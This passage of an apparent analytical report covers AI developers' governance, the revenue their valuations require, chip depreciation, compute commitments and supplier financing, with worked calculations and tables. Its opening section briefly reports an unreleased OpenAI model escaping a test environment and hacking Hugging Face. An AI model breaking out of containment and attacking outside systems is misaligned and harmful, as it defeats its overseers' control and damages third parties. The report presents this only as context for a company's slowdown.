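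Rivals' safety commitments are conditional too. OpenAI said in its April 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company can relax its rules when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

OpenAI has slowed down on its own at least once. After one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run. Altman said safety was "more important than any company's momentum", according to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. This counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, but the delay followed a public failure that threatened the business, so it is weak evidence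 that a company would stop before anything went wrong.

### Whether shareholders can force the pace

Anthropic's public shareholders have little formal power, because the founders can outvote them with a special share and the trust elects most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

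These arrangements protect Anthropic from shareholders' votes, but it still depends on its share price because it pays its staff largely in stock and may need to sell more shares to meet computing commitments that far exceed its cash. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They have the most money at stake, while the trustees were chosen because they have none. The founders' charitable pledges reduce their own conflict of interest, but not that of most employees.

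Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nine months before its listing, when it had no public shareholders to push it. Founder control leaves such decisions to the founders, who judged that they had to keep up with competitors.

OpenAI's structure gives a non-profit more power on paper. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. A foundation committee can also halt a model's release. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the structure took effect in October 2025. The foundation then owned about 26% of the company, so its wealth, unlike that of Anthropic's trustees, depends on the share price of the company it oversees.

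OpenAI's earlier non-profit board had similar powers in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Many of them were about to be able to sell their stakes at a valuation of $86 billion, and employees of both companies now have far more to lose.

Meta and Alphabet have no comparable body. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a little over half of Alphabet's. Other shareholders who think either company is wasting money on AI can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. Amazon's shareholders get one vote per share and could in principle replace Jassy, yet Amazon planned to spend more in 2026 than either Meta or Alphabet.

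## How much revenue the valuations and data centres need

AI companies need enough revenue from customers to pay for their data centres and give shareholders a return. How much they need depends mostly on profit margins, the return investors want and how quickly chips lose their value.

### The revenue a $1.5 trillion company needs

At its listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on the fully diluted count. It pays no dividend, so an investor who wants 12% a year can get it only from a higher share price. Three steps give the revenue the company needs in five years:

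1. It must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁵ = $2.64 trillion.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, its profit must be $106 billion.
3. If it keeps 25% of revenue as profit after tax, its revenue must be $423 billion.

That is slightly less than Alphabet's revenue today. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized, so it would have to grow by about 44% a year. From the October run rate of $81 billion, it would have to grow by 39% a year.

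The table varies the margin and the multiple of profit that investors pay in 2031. The growth rates in brackets start from $68 billion.

| Net margin | 15 times profit | 25 times profit | 35 times profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1,175 billion (77%) | $705 billion (60%) | $504 billion (49%) |
| 25% | $705 billion (60%) | $423 billion (44%) | $302 billion (35%) |
| 35% | $504 billion (49%) | $302 billion (35%) | $216 billion (26%) |

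Anthropic is still far from a 25% net margin. Excluding the donation charge, its operating profit in the third quarter was about 8% of revenue, or 6% after a 25% tax. At a 6% margin, it would need $1.8 trillion of revenue, more than twice what any company has ever sold in a year.

The growth looks less daunting in dollars. To reach $423 billion a year, quarterly revenue has to rise by an average of $4.4 billion each quarter for five years. It rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third, so Anthropic could hit the target without its quarterly increases getting any larger. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the one before. If each increase were 10% smaller than the last, revenue would reach only about $240 billion a year.

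The fully diluted count leaves out shares that Anthropic has yet to promise. If it issues 3% more shares each year to pay staff or raise money, the revenue it needs to give existing shareholders the same return rises to $490 billion. It needs about $620 billion to give that return to someone who bought at the 3 December price, which valued the company at $2.2 trillion.

The same steps give a required annual revenue of about $350 billion for OpenAI at its autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was running at $40 billion a year, so it would have to grow by 55% a year. The company is also starting from heavy losses. Together the two companies would need about $775 billion, more than half of the roughly $1.4 trillion that the research firm Gartner expected the world to spend on software in 2026.

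### PitchBook's model and what Anthropic has since disclosed

In June 2026 PitchBook asked what Anthropic would have to earn in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. It assumed that shareholders require 12% a year and that free cash flow grows by 3% a year after 2030. The company's value in 2030 is then:

free cash flow ÷ (12% − 3%)

Free cash flow of $135 billion makes the company worth $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $950 billion after discounting for four years. PitchBook gave a range of $120 billion to $135 billion for the free cash flow needed. It thought a company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% could turn 30% to 35% of revenue into free cash flow, which would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

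| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow in 2030 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $120–135 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | $1,150–1,650 billion |

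PitchBook presents gross margin as what decides the valuation, but it also cuts revenue by more than half in its bear case. With revenue of $400 billion and the bear case's cash margins, the company would be worth about $500 billion. So a poor margin alone would roughly halve the valuation, and the rest of the 70% to 81% fall comes from lower revenue.

The model also treats 2030 as the end of growth, which PitchBook calls a conservative convention. Dividing 2030 free cash flow by 9% values the company at about 11 times that cash flow, a low price for a company that had just multiplied its revenue several times over. If investors paid 25 times free cash flow, a $965 billion valuation would require revenue of only $175 billion to $200 billion. At the listing valuation, PitchBook's method would require revenue of $540 billion to $700 billion.

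Anthropic's prospectus let investors check half of PitchBook's model. PitchBook had estimated gross margin by subtracting computing costs from revenue, and put those costs at 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and 56 cents in the second. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, collected the figures from the filing. The actual costs were about 72 cents in the first quarter, 48 cents in the second and 58 cents in the third.

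On PitchBook's measure, the margin therefore rose to 52% and then fell to 42%, barely inside the range the valuation needed. PitchBook had said that if the margin fell back in the third quarter, when Anthropic began paying full price for capacity rented from SpaceX, the second-quarter improvement came only from timing. That conclusion seems too harsh, because Anthropic also bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If long-term contracts had halved the price of that capacity, computing would have cost 43 cents per dollar of revenue.

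Sacra warns that the measure is not a true gross margin, since it includes the cost of computing that doesn't serve customers, such as training. Anthropic's margin on serving customers could be much higher. But for shareholders, training is a running cost as long as sales depend on new models.

Anthropic's revenue is on course to beat the $35 billion to $44 billion that PitchBook expected for 2026. It had reached $33.2 billion by the end of September, and three more months at October's pace would make it about $53 billion. PitchBook also assumed that existing customers would spend 40% more each year, but according to Sacra they were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. That pace can't last, because many of those customers had barely started using Claude a year earlier.

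Other analysts' answers differ mainly in their assumptions:

- Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculated that a $2 trillion company would need $519 billion of revenue by 2031. They assumed a 10% return, 21.3 times profit and a 23.7% net margin. Over five years those inputs actually give about $640 billion, and $519 billion corresponds to roughly three years of returns, so their article understates its own case.
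- New Constructs needed $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 for the same valuation, as Dina reports, because it assumed that Anthropic would keep only 10% of revenue as operating profit after tax. A 25% margin would give the same profit on $1.4 trillion.

New Constructs' lowest estimate of Anthropic's value, $144 billion, is hard to defend. In that scenario Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035, as much as Meta earned in the past year. At 20 times that profit, discounted at 10% a year, Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion today. To reach $144 billion, New Constructs must be deducting a great deal of investment before 2035 or giving the business very little value after it.

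Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). Revenue would then have to grow by nearly 30% a year for three years to reach the $423 billion. The projection dates from August, before the third-quarter slowdown was public.

Anthropic has committed to buy roughly enough computing for the projected revenue, but not for the higher revenue its share price implies. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, with $69.8 billion in the first year and an average of $116 billion a year after that. If computing keeps costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, $116 billion supports revenue of $200 billion. To sell twice as much, Anthropic would have to sign more computing contracts or earn far more from each chip.

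### What a data centre has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, $60 billion of it on chips and $40 billion on buildings that last 20 years. The buildings cost $2 billion a year. If the chips last five years, they cost $12 billion a year, for a total of $14 billion. If they last three, they cost $20 billion a year and the total is $22 billion.

These totals only recover the money spent. The last column of the table adds a 10% yearly return, calculated like the equal payments on a mortgage. None of the figures includes electricity, staff or repairs.

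| Chip life | Yearly cost | Yearly cost with a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $22.0 billion | $28.8 billion |
| 5 years | $14.0 billion | $20.5 billion |
| 6 years | $12.0 billion | $18.5 billion |

Chips may account for a larger share of the cost than this. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, which would raise the yearly cost to $17 billion if the equipment lasts five years and nearly $28 billion if it lasts three.

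The largest cloud companies planned to spend about $750 billion in 2026. To earn a 10% return, that year's spending has to bring in about $154 billion a year if the chips last five years, or $216 billion if they last three. If the companies spent the same amount every year for five years, they would need to bring in about $770 billion a year by the fifth year with five-year chips, before paying for power.

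AI laboratories don't have to supply all of that revenue. Google and Meta use many of their chips for search and advertising, and thousands of other businesses rent computing power. But Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of only $108 billion a year, and they can't pay all of it to their suppliers. The cloud companies are therefore counting on much larger customers than they have now, or on large gains in their own businesses.

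### How long AI chips last

In November 2025, Michael Burry accused five technology companies of overstating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation, the yearly charge for wear and obsolescence, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Darden's *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a University of Virginia teaching case, quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry contrasted Nvidia's product cycle of 12 to 18 months with the four to six years over which the companies depreciate their chips (Duprey, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*, 2026).

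The companies have lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Jordan Nanos on hyperscaler IT asset life extension* (2025), a summary of a broadcast interview, reports that these rose from between three and five years in 2020 to five or six by 2025. Microsoft and Alphabet both went from four years to six. Meta moved to five and a half years at the start of 2025 and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. Amazon went to six years in 2024 but a year later shortened the life of some servers and network equipment to five because AI was developing faster.

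Burry's estimate of $176 billion is about $59 billion a year. In the example above, cutting chip life from five years to three costs an extra $8 billion a year for every $100 billion spent, so his figure corresponds to roughly $730 billion of data centres. The largest cloud companies planned to spend more than that in 2026 alone. If chips last only three years, his estimate is probably too low.

However, older chips remain useful after new ones come out. Owners can move them from training the best models to answering routine questions, and a chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2025 that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company quickly rented out a batch of H100 chips, a 2022 model, at 95% of the original price after their first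 contract ended. Both companies depend on customers believing that chips last. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm Alpine Macro, which sells no chips, also thought the fears were overstated.

Rental prices are better evidence than any of these statements. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and for $2 to $3 in 2025. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year contract then rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That rise is hard to reconcile with a three-year life, because the chip's design was already four years old. But a shortage caused the rise, and if data centres opened faster than demand grew, the oldest chips would be the first to sit idle.

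Burry has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on when chips stop working. Companies usually spread a chip's cost evenly over its life, though the chip earns most of its money early. If rent starts at $100 and falls by 30% a year, the chip earns about three quarters of its six-year total in the first three years, but the company records only half of its cost in that time. Profits look too high at first and too low later. During a boom, when most chips are new, this overstates profits across the industry even if every chip lasts six years.

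The companies publish their assumptions and investors can redo the sums, so "fraud" is still the wrong word. Yardeni QuickTakes, a market research service, calls the concern reasonable because technology companies have led the growth in expected profits for the S&P 500. Some executives seem to share it. The blogger Friedman quotes a 2025 remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about slowing some purchases to avoid being stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation".

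The accounting life of chips affects how soon investors notice if the chips don't earn back their cost, but not how much cash the company has spent. For a laboratory that rents chips, like Anthropic, how long the chips are expected to last affects the rent. A supplier that expects them to last three years has to charge about 40% more than one that expects five.

### Whether businesses will buy enough

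By September 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. They supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. If large customers supplied the same share of $423 billion in revenue, Anthropic would need about 143,000 of them at that average, or its existing ones would have to spend $26 million each. The United States has only about 20,000 companies with 500 or more employees, so most of the growth would have to come from higher spending per customer.

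Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers are free to leave. Anthropic's contracted but undelivered sales came to only $13.8 billion, less than one quarter's revenue.

Customers will keep increasing their spending only if AI makes them money, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. PwC's survey of chief executives, published in January 2026, found that 56% had gained neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while 12% had gained both. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* lists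 finance chiefs' doubts about returns among the main threats to Anthropic's sales.

These surveys came before most of the year's new models. They also cover whole companies, while most spending on Claude is for particular tasks, above all programming. Even for programming, the results of careful studies have been less impressive than the sales. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in a randomised trial in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. In a follow-up published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many programmers now refused to do tasks without AI.

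Companies report much larger gains on single processes. PwC, for instance, says it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC sells such projects to clients, and a faster process raises profit only if the company needs fewer people or wins more business.

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The four countries surveyed produce about $43 trillion a year, so that gain would be worth roughly $600 billion a year. If customers paid a fifth of that to AI companies, it would come to $120 billion, hardly more than Anthropic and OpenAI already earn worldwide. Either the executives underestimated the gain, or many customers are paying for benefits they don't yet have.

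For the two companies to earn $775 billion at the same one-fifth share, AI would have to create about $3.9 trillion of value a year, or 3.2% of world output. Reaching that in five years would take about 0.6% of extra productivity a year. American productivity growth sped up by roughly twice as much during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. The valuations therefore require a productivity gain of that kind across the whole world, with two companies collecting an unusually large share of it, but they don't require superintelligence.

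### Falling prices and open-weight rivals

AI companies charge business users mainly by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. If prices fall, usage has to grow faster than revenue. The yearly growth in usage that Anthropic needs is:

1.44 ÷ (1 − yearly fall in price) − 1

Nolan reports $600 million of price cuts and discounts for the third quarter, which means prices fell by about 3.4% in the quarter, or 13% a year. At that rate, usage would have to grow by 66% a year. If prices halved every year, usage would have to nearly triple every year and would end up at about 200 times its starting level.

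Prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen much faster than that. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Anthropic has avoided most of this decline by selling better models. Its Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in 2025, and Opus 5.5 costs $4, but customers can now also buy Fable 5.1 at $10. As long as enough customers choose the best model, the average price falls slowly.

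22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, calculated how Anthropic's revenue would depend on price and computing capacity. With two gigawatts of capacity, 60% in use and half of that sold to customers at $1.75 per million tokens, annual revenue would be $45 billion. With seven gigawatts, better chips and a price of $1.00, it would be more than $200 billion. Under the seven-gigawatt assumptions, reaching $423 billion would take about 15 gigawatts and 16 times as many tokens as in the two-gigawatt case. At $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, the data centres would cost $740 billion to $890 billion.

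Open-weight models threaten this plan by holding prices down. Cursor, possibly one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers worried about sending data to China can use Kimi K3 through American providers that run it on servers in the United States and don't store the data. OpenAI has been cutting prices too. According to Sacra, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in one week of August, when Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models, since a customer can use several times as many tokens for the same money.

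New Constructs concludes that open models leave Anthropic without pricing power or a viable business. Anthropic's sales so far contradict the stronger part of that claim. Customers spent twelve times as much on Claude in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, even though cheaper models were available all year. PitchBook thinks a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that customers who have built Claude into their software and compliance procedures will be slower to leave. Cursor's example suggests that the largest customers, who have the most to save, are also the most able to switch.

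Competition would probably reduce margins before it reduced sales. Suppose Anthropic reached a 25% net margin and then had to cut prices by 20% while its usage and costs stayed the same. Its net margin would drop to 12.5%, and the revenue it needed would double from $423 billion to about $846 billion.

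## How suppliers and lenders finance the spending

AI companies are ordering computing power for customers they don't have yet, and some of the money comes from the companies that sell it to them. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 in an AI company:

1. The chip maker pays $1 for new shares in the AI company.
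2. The AI company spends the $1 on chips that cost 30 cents to make.
3. The chip maker reports $1 of sales and 70 cents of profit. The AI company reports that it has raised $1 and has more capacity to sell.
4. If later investors pay twice as much for the shares, the chip maker can report a further gain of $1.

The chip maker now has 30 cents less cash than it started with, and no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. That is a good trade if the AI company uses the chips to earn money from the public. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses $1 on the shares, which is more than its 70 cents of profit and leaves it 30 cents worse off. When a cloud company makes the investment, the AI company returns the dollar more slowly, by paying for computing over several years.

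### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The investment terms below come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the minimum purchases come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested | $8.0 billion in notes, 2023–2025; $5.0 billion in shares, 2026 | about $10.0 billion in shares, 2026, on top of an older stake |
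| Further funding | up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion tied to computing capacity | up to $20 billion until December 2030, tied to revenue and other conditions |
| Limit on ownership | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Even if Amazon pays the full $28 billion in the table and Google the full $30 billion, each amount would cover only about a quarter of what Anthropic has to spend with that company. The rest must come from customers or other investors, so these deals are only partly circular.

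Amazon has far more at stake as a shareholder in Anthropic than as its supplier. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September, about 18 times what it had paid. If Amazon kept 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion as profit, it would earn $33 billion over ten years, and a 14% fall in the value of its holding would cancel that out. That value is also uncertain, because Amazon recorded $146.2 billion for the same notes that Anthropic recorded at $130.5 billion on the same day.

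Google can defer its further funding if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, which is when Anthropic is likely to need the money most. Anthropic says it has always beaten the targets. Rijo, who read the contract, puts the conditional funding at $30 billion, which would fit the $40 billion total reported in the spring, but Alphabet's filings give $20 billion.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, lists all three companies as Anthropic's investors, suppliers, resellers and rivals. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

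### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Jensen Huang estimated that each gigawatt would include $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, ten gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $350 billion in sales, and its investment would have funded nearly 30% of OpenAI's purchases. The letter was not binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round instead.

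OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, which owns part of it, are better documented. Leaked accounts for 2025 show that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, supplied about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft about 50 times as much as it earned from Microsoft.

### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

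SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, so their contract is an ordinary sale, though it is unusually easy to end. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice. By October, new agreements had raised the most Anthropic could pay in total to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December. Neither company can cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027.

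Anthropic could leave both agreements by the end of May 2027 if it gave notice as early as possible. It would pay at most about $19 billion from December until then, so most of the $120.5 billion is optional.

SpaceX can also end the contract. It owns xAI, so Anthropic is renting from a competitor that could take the capacity back at short notice. Doing so would be expensive for SpaceX, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. In June, SpaceX cited the exit clause as grounds for not filing the contract with regulators (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

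### Real and invented demand

Supplier finance is common in other industries, and car makers have lent money to their customers for a century. It speeds up real demand if the buyer's own customers will eventually pay enough to cover the cost, but it creates artificial demand if the buyer could never pay without the seller's money.

Telecom equipment makers lent heavily to their own customers around 2000. Lucent, then one of the largest, had promised its customers about $8 billion of financing, close to a quarter of its yearly sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. As more customers failed or stopped ordering, Lucent lost both money it had lent and future sales, and its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

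Today's deals look sounder in several respects. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its computing cost $9.9 billion. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have mostly bought shares or notes that convert into shares, and shareholders can't bankrupt a company by demanding repayment. The three companies can also afford to lose the money. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI and the $10 billion it offered Anthropic in 2025 together equal about half of Nvidia's sales in a single quarter of 2026. AI chips are also in heavy use, whereas much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years.

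The comparison is less comforting for OpenAI, which spends more than $2 for every dollar its customers pay and relies on investors for the rest. It is also worrying for Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of debt on chips that Anthropic rents and offered to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent. Together these come to as much as $71 billion, more than Broadcom's sales of $64 billion in its 2025 financial year. Relative to sales, that is more than four times what Lucent promised all of its customers combined, although Anthropic is much better able to pay than Winstar was.

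Anthropic's commitments for late 2027 to 2030 are about $117 billion a year, three times the rate at which it was spending on computing in the third quarter, so its current sales also don't prove that it will need everything it has ordered.

### Anthropic's commitments, from $518 billion to $901 billion

The reported total of Anthropic's compute commitments rose from $518 billion in September 2026 to about $800 billion in October and $895.4 billion in early November. New and enlarged contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for only about $60 billion of the increase. Most of it comes from counting more kinds of contract.

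*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives the amounts in the leaked draft. The October amounts come from Zinner and Kahn, with AMD's carried over from the draft.

| Supplier | Leaked draft | October filing | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | only after a serious breach by Google |
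| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over $20 billion | over $20 billion | depends on price, financing and other terms |
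| Nscale and Lambda | not counted | about $85 billion | partly depends on the suppliers' financing and sites |
| More Google chips, 2028–2031 | not counted | $125–150 billion | an estimate that depends on delivery and price |
| **Total** | **$518 billion** | **$781–806 billion** | |

The October sum matches the roughly $800 billion that Parekh (2026) gives in *AI*. Reuters also reported that about 80% of the draft total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for exactly that share. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

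The November total of $895.4 billion covers purchases and leases of every kind, but it leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for more Google chips. The supplier contracts in the table add up to about $675 billion when Google's higher November minimum and $11.6 billion for the cloud company Akamai are included, so at least $220 billion must be for data-centre leases and other contracts that the earlier counts omitted. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised the total again on 10 November, to $900.9 billion. Adding the extra Google chips would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

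Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion is harder to compare with the others. Forlini reached it by adding the cost of the extra Google chips to $417 billion, which she describes as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe the $417 billion as future leases. Their description is more plausible because the terms range from one to twenty years.

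Some of the $895.4 billion may never fall due. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts was payable before October 2027. Lambda, for example, loses $34.9 billion of its contract if it can't secure a site, and Nscale has promised only to use its best efforts to raise the money it needs. Under these conditions, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for data centres that are never built, but it could then be short of capacity.

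### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's original total of $1.4 trillion, since cut to about $600 billion by 2030, probably included plans such as the Nvidia letter, which obliged nobody to buy anything. By February 2026 OpenAI had also announced these contracts:

- $300 billion with Oracle over about five years
- $250 billion with Microsoft
- $138 billion with Amazon, after adding $100 billion to an earlier deal
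- $22.4 billion with CoreWeave

These contracts total about $710 billion, more than OpenAI now plans to spend by 2030. They could still fit the plan if enough of the spending falls after 2030 or if OpenAI can reduce or delay its purchases. Investors can't check whether either is true, because OpenAI has not published the terms. Such terms matter a great deal. For example, the $110 billion Anthropic owes Amazon is a much firmer obligation than the $120.5 billion offered to SpaceX.

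### If Anthropic's revenue falls short

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to beat nine times out of ten. Anthropic has not published those forecasts, so outsiders cannot check whether its current commitments are that cautious, but a rough calculation shows how large a shortfall in growth it could survive.

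Anthropic had about $264 billion available after its listing, including an unused credit line. It has committed to spend $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its other cash costs were at an annual rate of about $18 billion in the third quarter.

- If revenue stayed at October's $81 billion a year, Anthropic would still have about $80 billion left at the end of 2030. The extra Google chips could use up all of that.
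- If revenue halved at once and stayed there, the money would run out in early 2030.

To cover its average costs from late 2027 onwards, Anthropic needs about $135 billion of revenue a year, two thirds more than its October run rate. That is far less than the $423 billion it needs in five years to justify its listing valuation. Slower growth could therefore cause Anthropic's shareholders heavy losses long before it stopped the company from paying its suppliers. But about $449 billion of commitments falls due after 2030, and Anthropic would have little cash left to meet them.

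Suppliers would also have reason to renegotiate. If Amazon drove Anthropic into bankruptcy over missed payments, it could destroy the value of its stake in Anthropic, which is worth more than twice the whole contract. Smaller suppliers are less able to make concessions. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 39% of Akamai's and about 23 times Nscale's.

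### Bonds, leases and private credit

Large cloud companies borrow mostly by selling bonds. If a data centre financed by an Alphabet bond stands empty, Alphabet still has to repay the bond from its search and advertising income. Lenders therefore accept low interest and don't need to judge whether a particular building will pay for itself.

With a lease, another company builds or buys the asset and often borrows against the tenant's promise to pay rent. The bitcoin-mining and data-centre company TeraWulf has leased a Kentucky site of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic for twenty years. That is several times the useful life of the chips. Under US accounting rules, a lease goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can start using the asset. Until then, investors have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. Sean cites $165 billion of such leases at Amazon.

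A chip lease can also be an expensive loan. Forlini reports five-year rents of $125.2 billion excluding interest, which is probably the principal of Broadcom's $161.2 billion of leases. If so, the $36 billion difference is interest, at about 10% a year.

Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. Fund managers such as Apollo and Blackstone lend money that comes largely from insurers and pension funds. They accept riskier or more complicated deals in return for higher interest. The loans rarely trade, so outsiders get little warning when one goes bad.

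Borrowing was already getting harder for smaller companies in the autumn. Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from anything other than AI data centres. SpaceX competes with those companies, so he has an interest in discouraging their customers. But Anthropic added a similar warning to its prospectus in November, saying that some suppliers might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they couldn't borrow.

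### Who loses if the tenant leaves

Anthropic rents some of its Google chips from a separate company set up to buy them and lease them out. That company, not Anthropic, owes the debt used to buy them. Before the deal closed, Augment reported that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Broadcom would support the A notes if the chips turned out to be worth too little, and it later guaranteed $29 billion of the debt.

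If Anthropic stopped paying before the company had repaid any of its $35.5 billion of debt, the company would sell the chips or rent them to someone else. If holders of the A notes are paid first and Broadcom's guarantee covers only them, the losses would be as follows.

| Value of the chips | Broadcom pays | Holders of A notes lose | Holders of B notes lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
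| $15 billion | $16 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The company's owners would lose their stake in all three cases. In practice, the debt would shrink as Anthropic paid rent, but the chips would also lose value. Broadcom would bear most of a large loss. Its chip sales would probably be falling at the same time, because whatever stopped Anthropic from paying would also make other buyers cautious.

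Rijo found that Broadcom also accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent, at 9% interest that rises to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. If $1 billion of rent went unpaid for five years, with interest compounded quarterly, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. This arrangement is more like Lucent's loans to its customers than any of the share purchases are.

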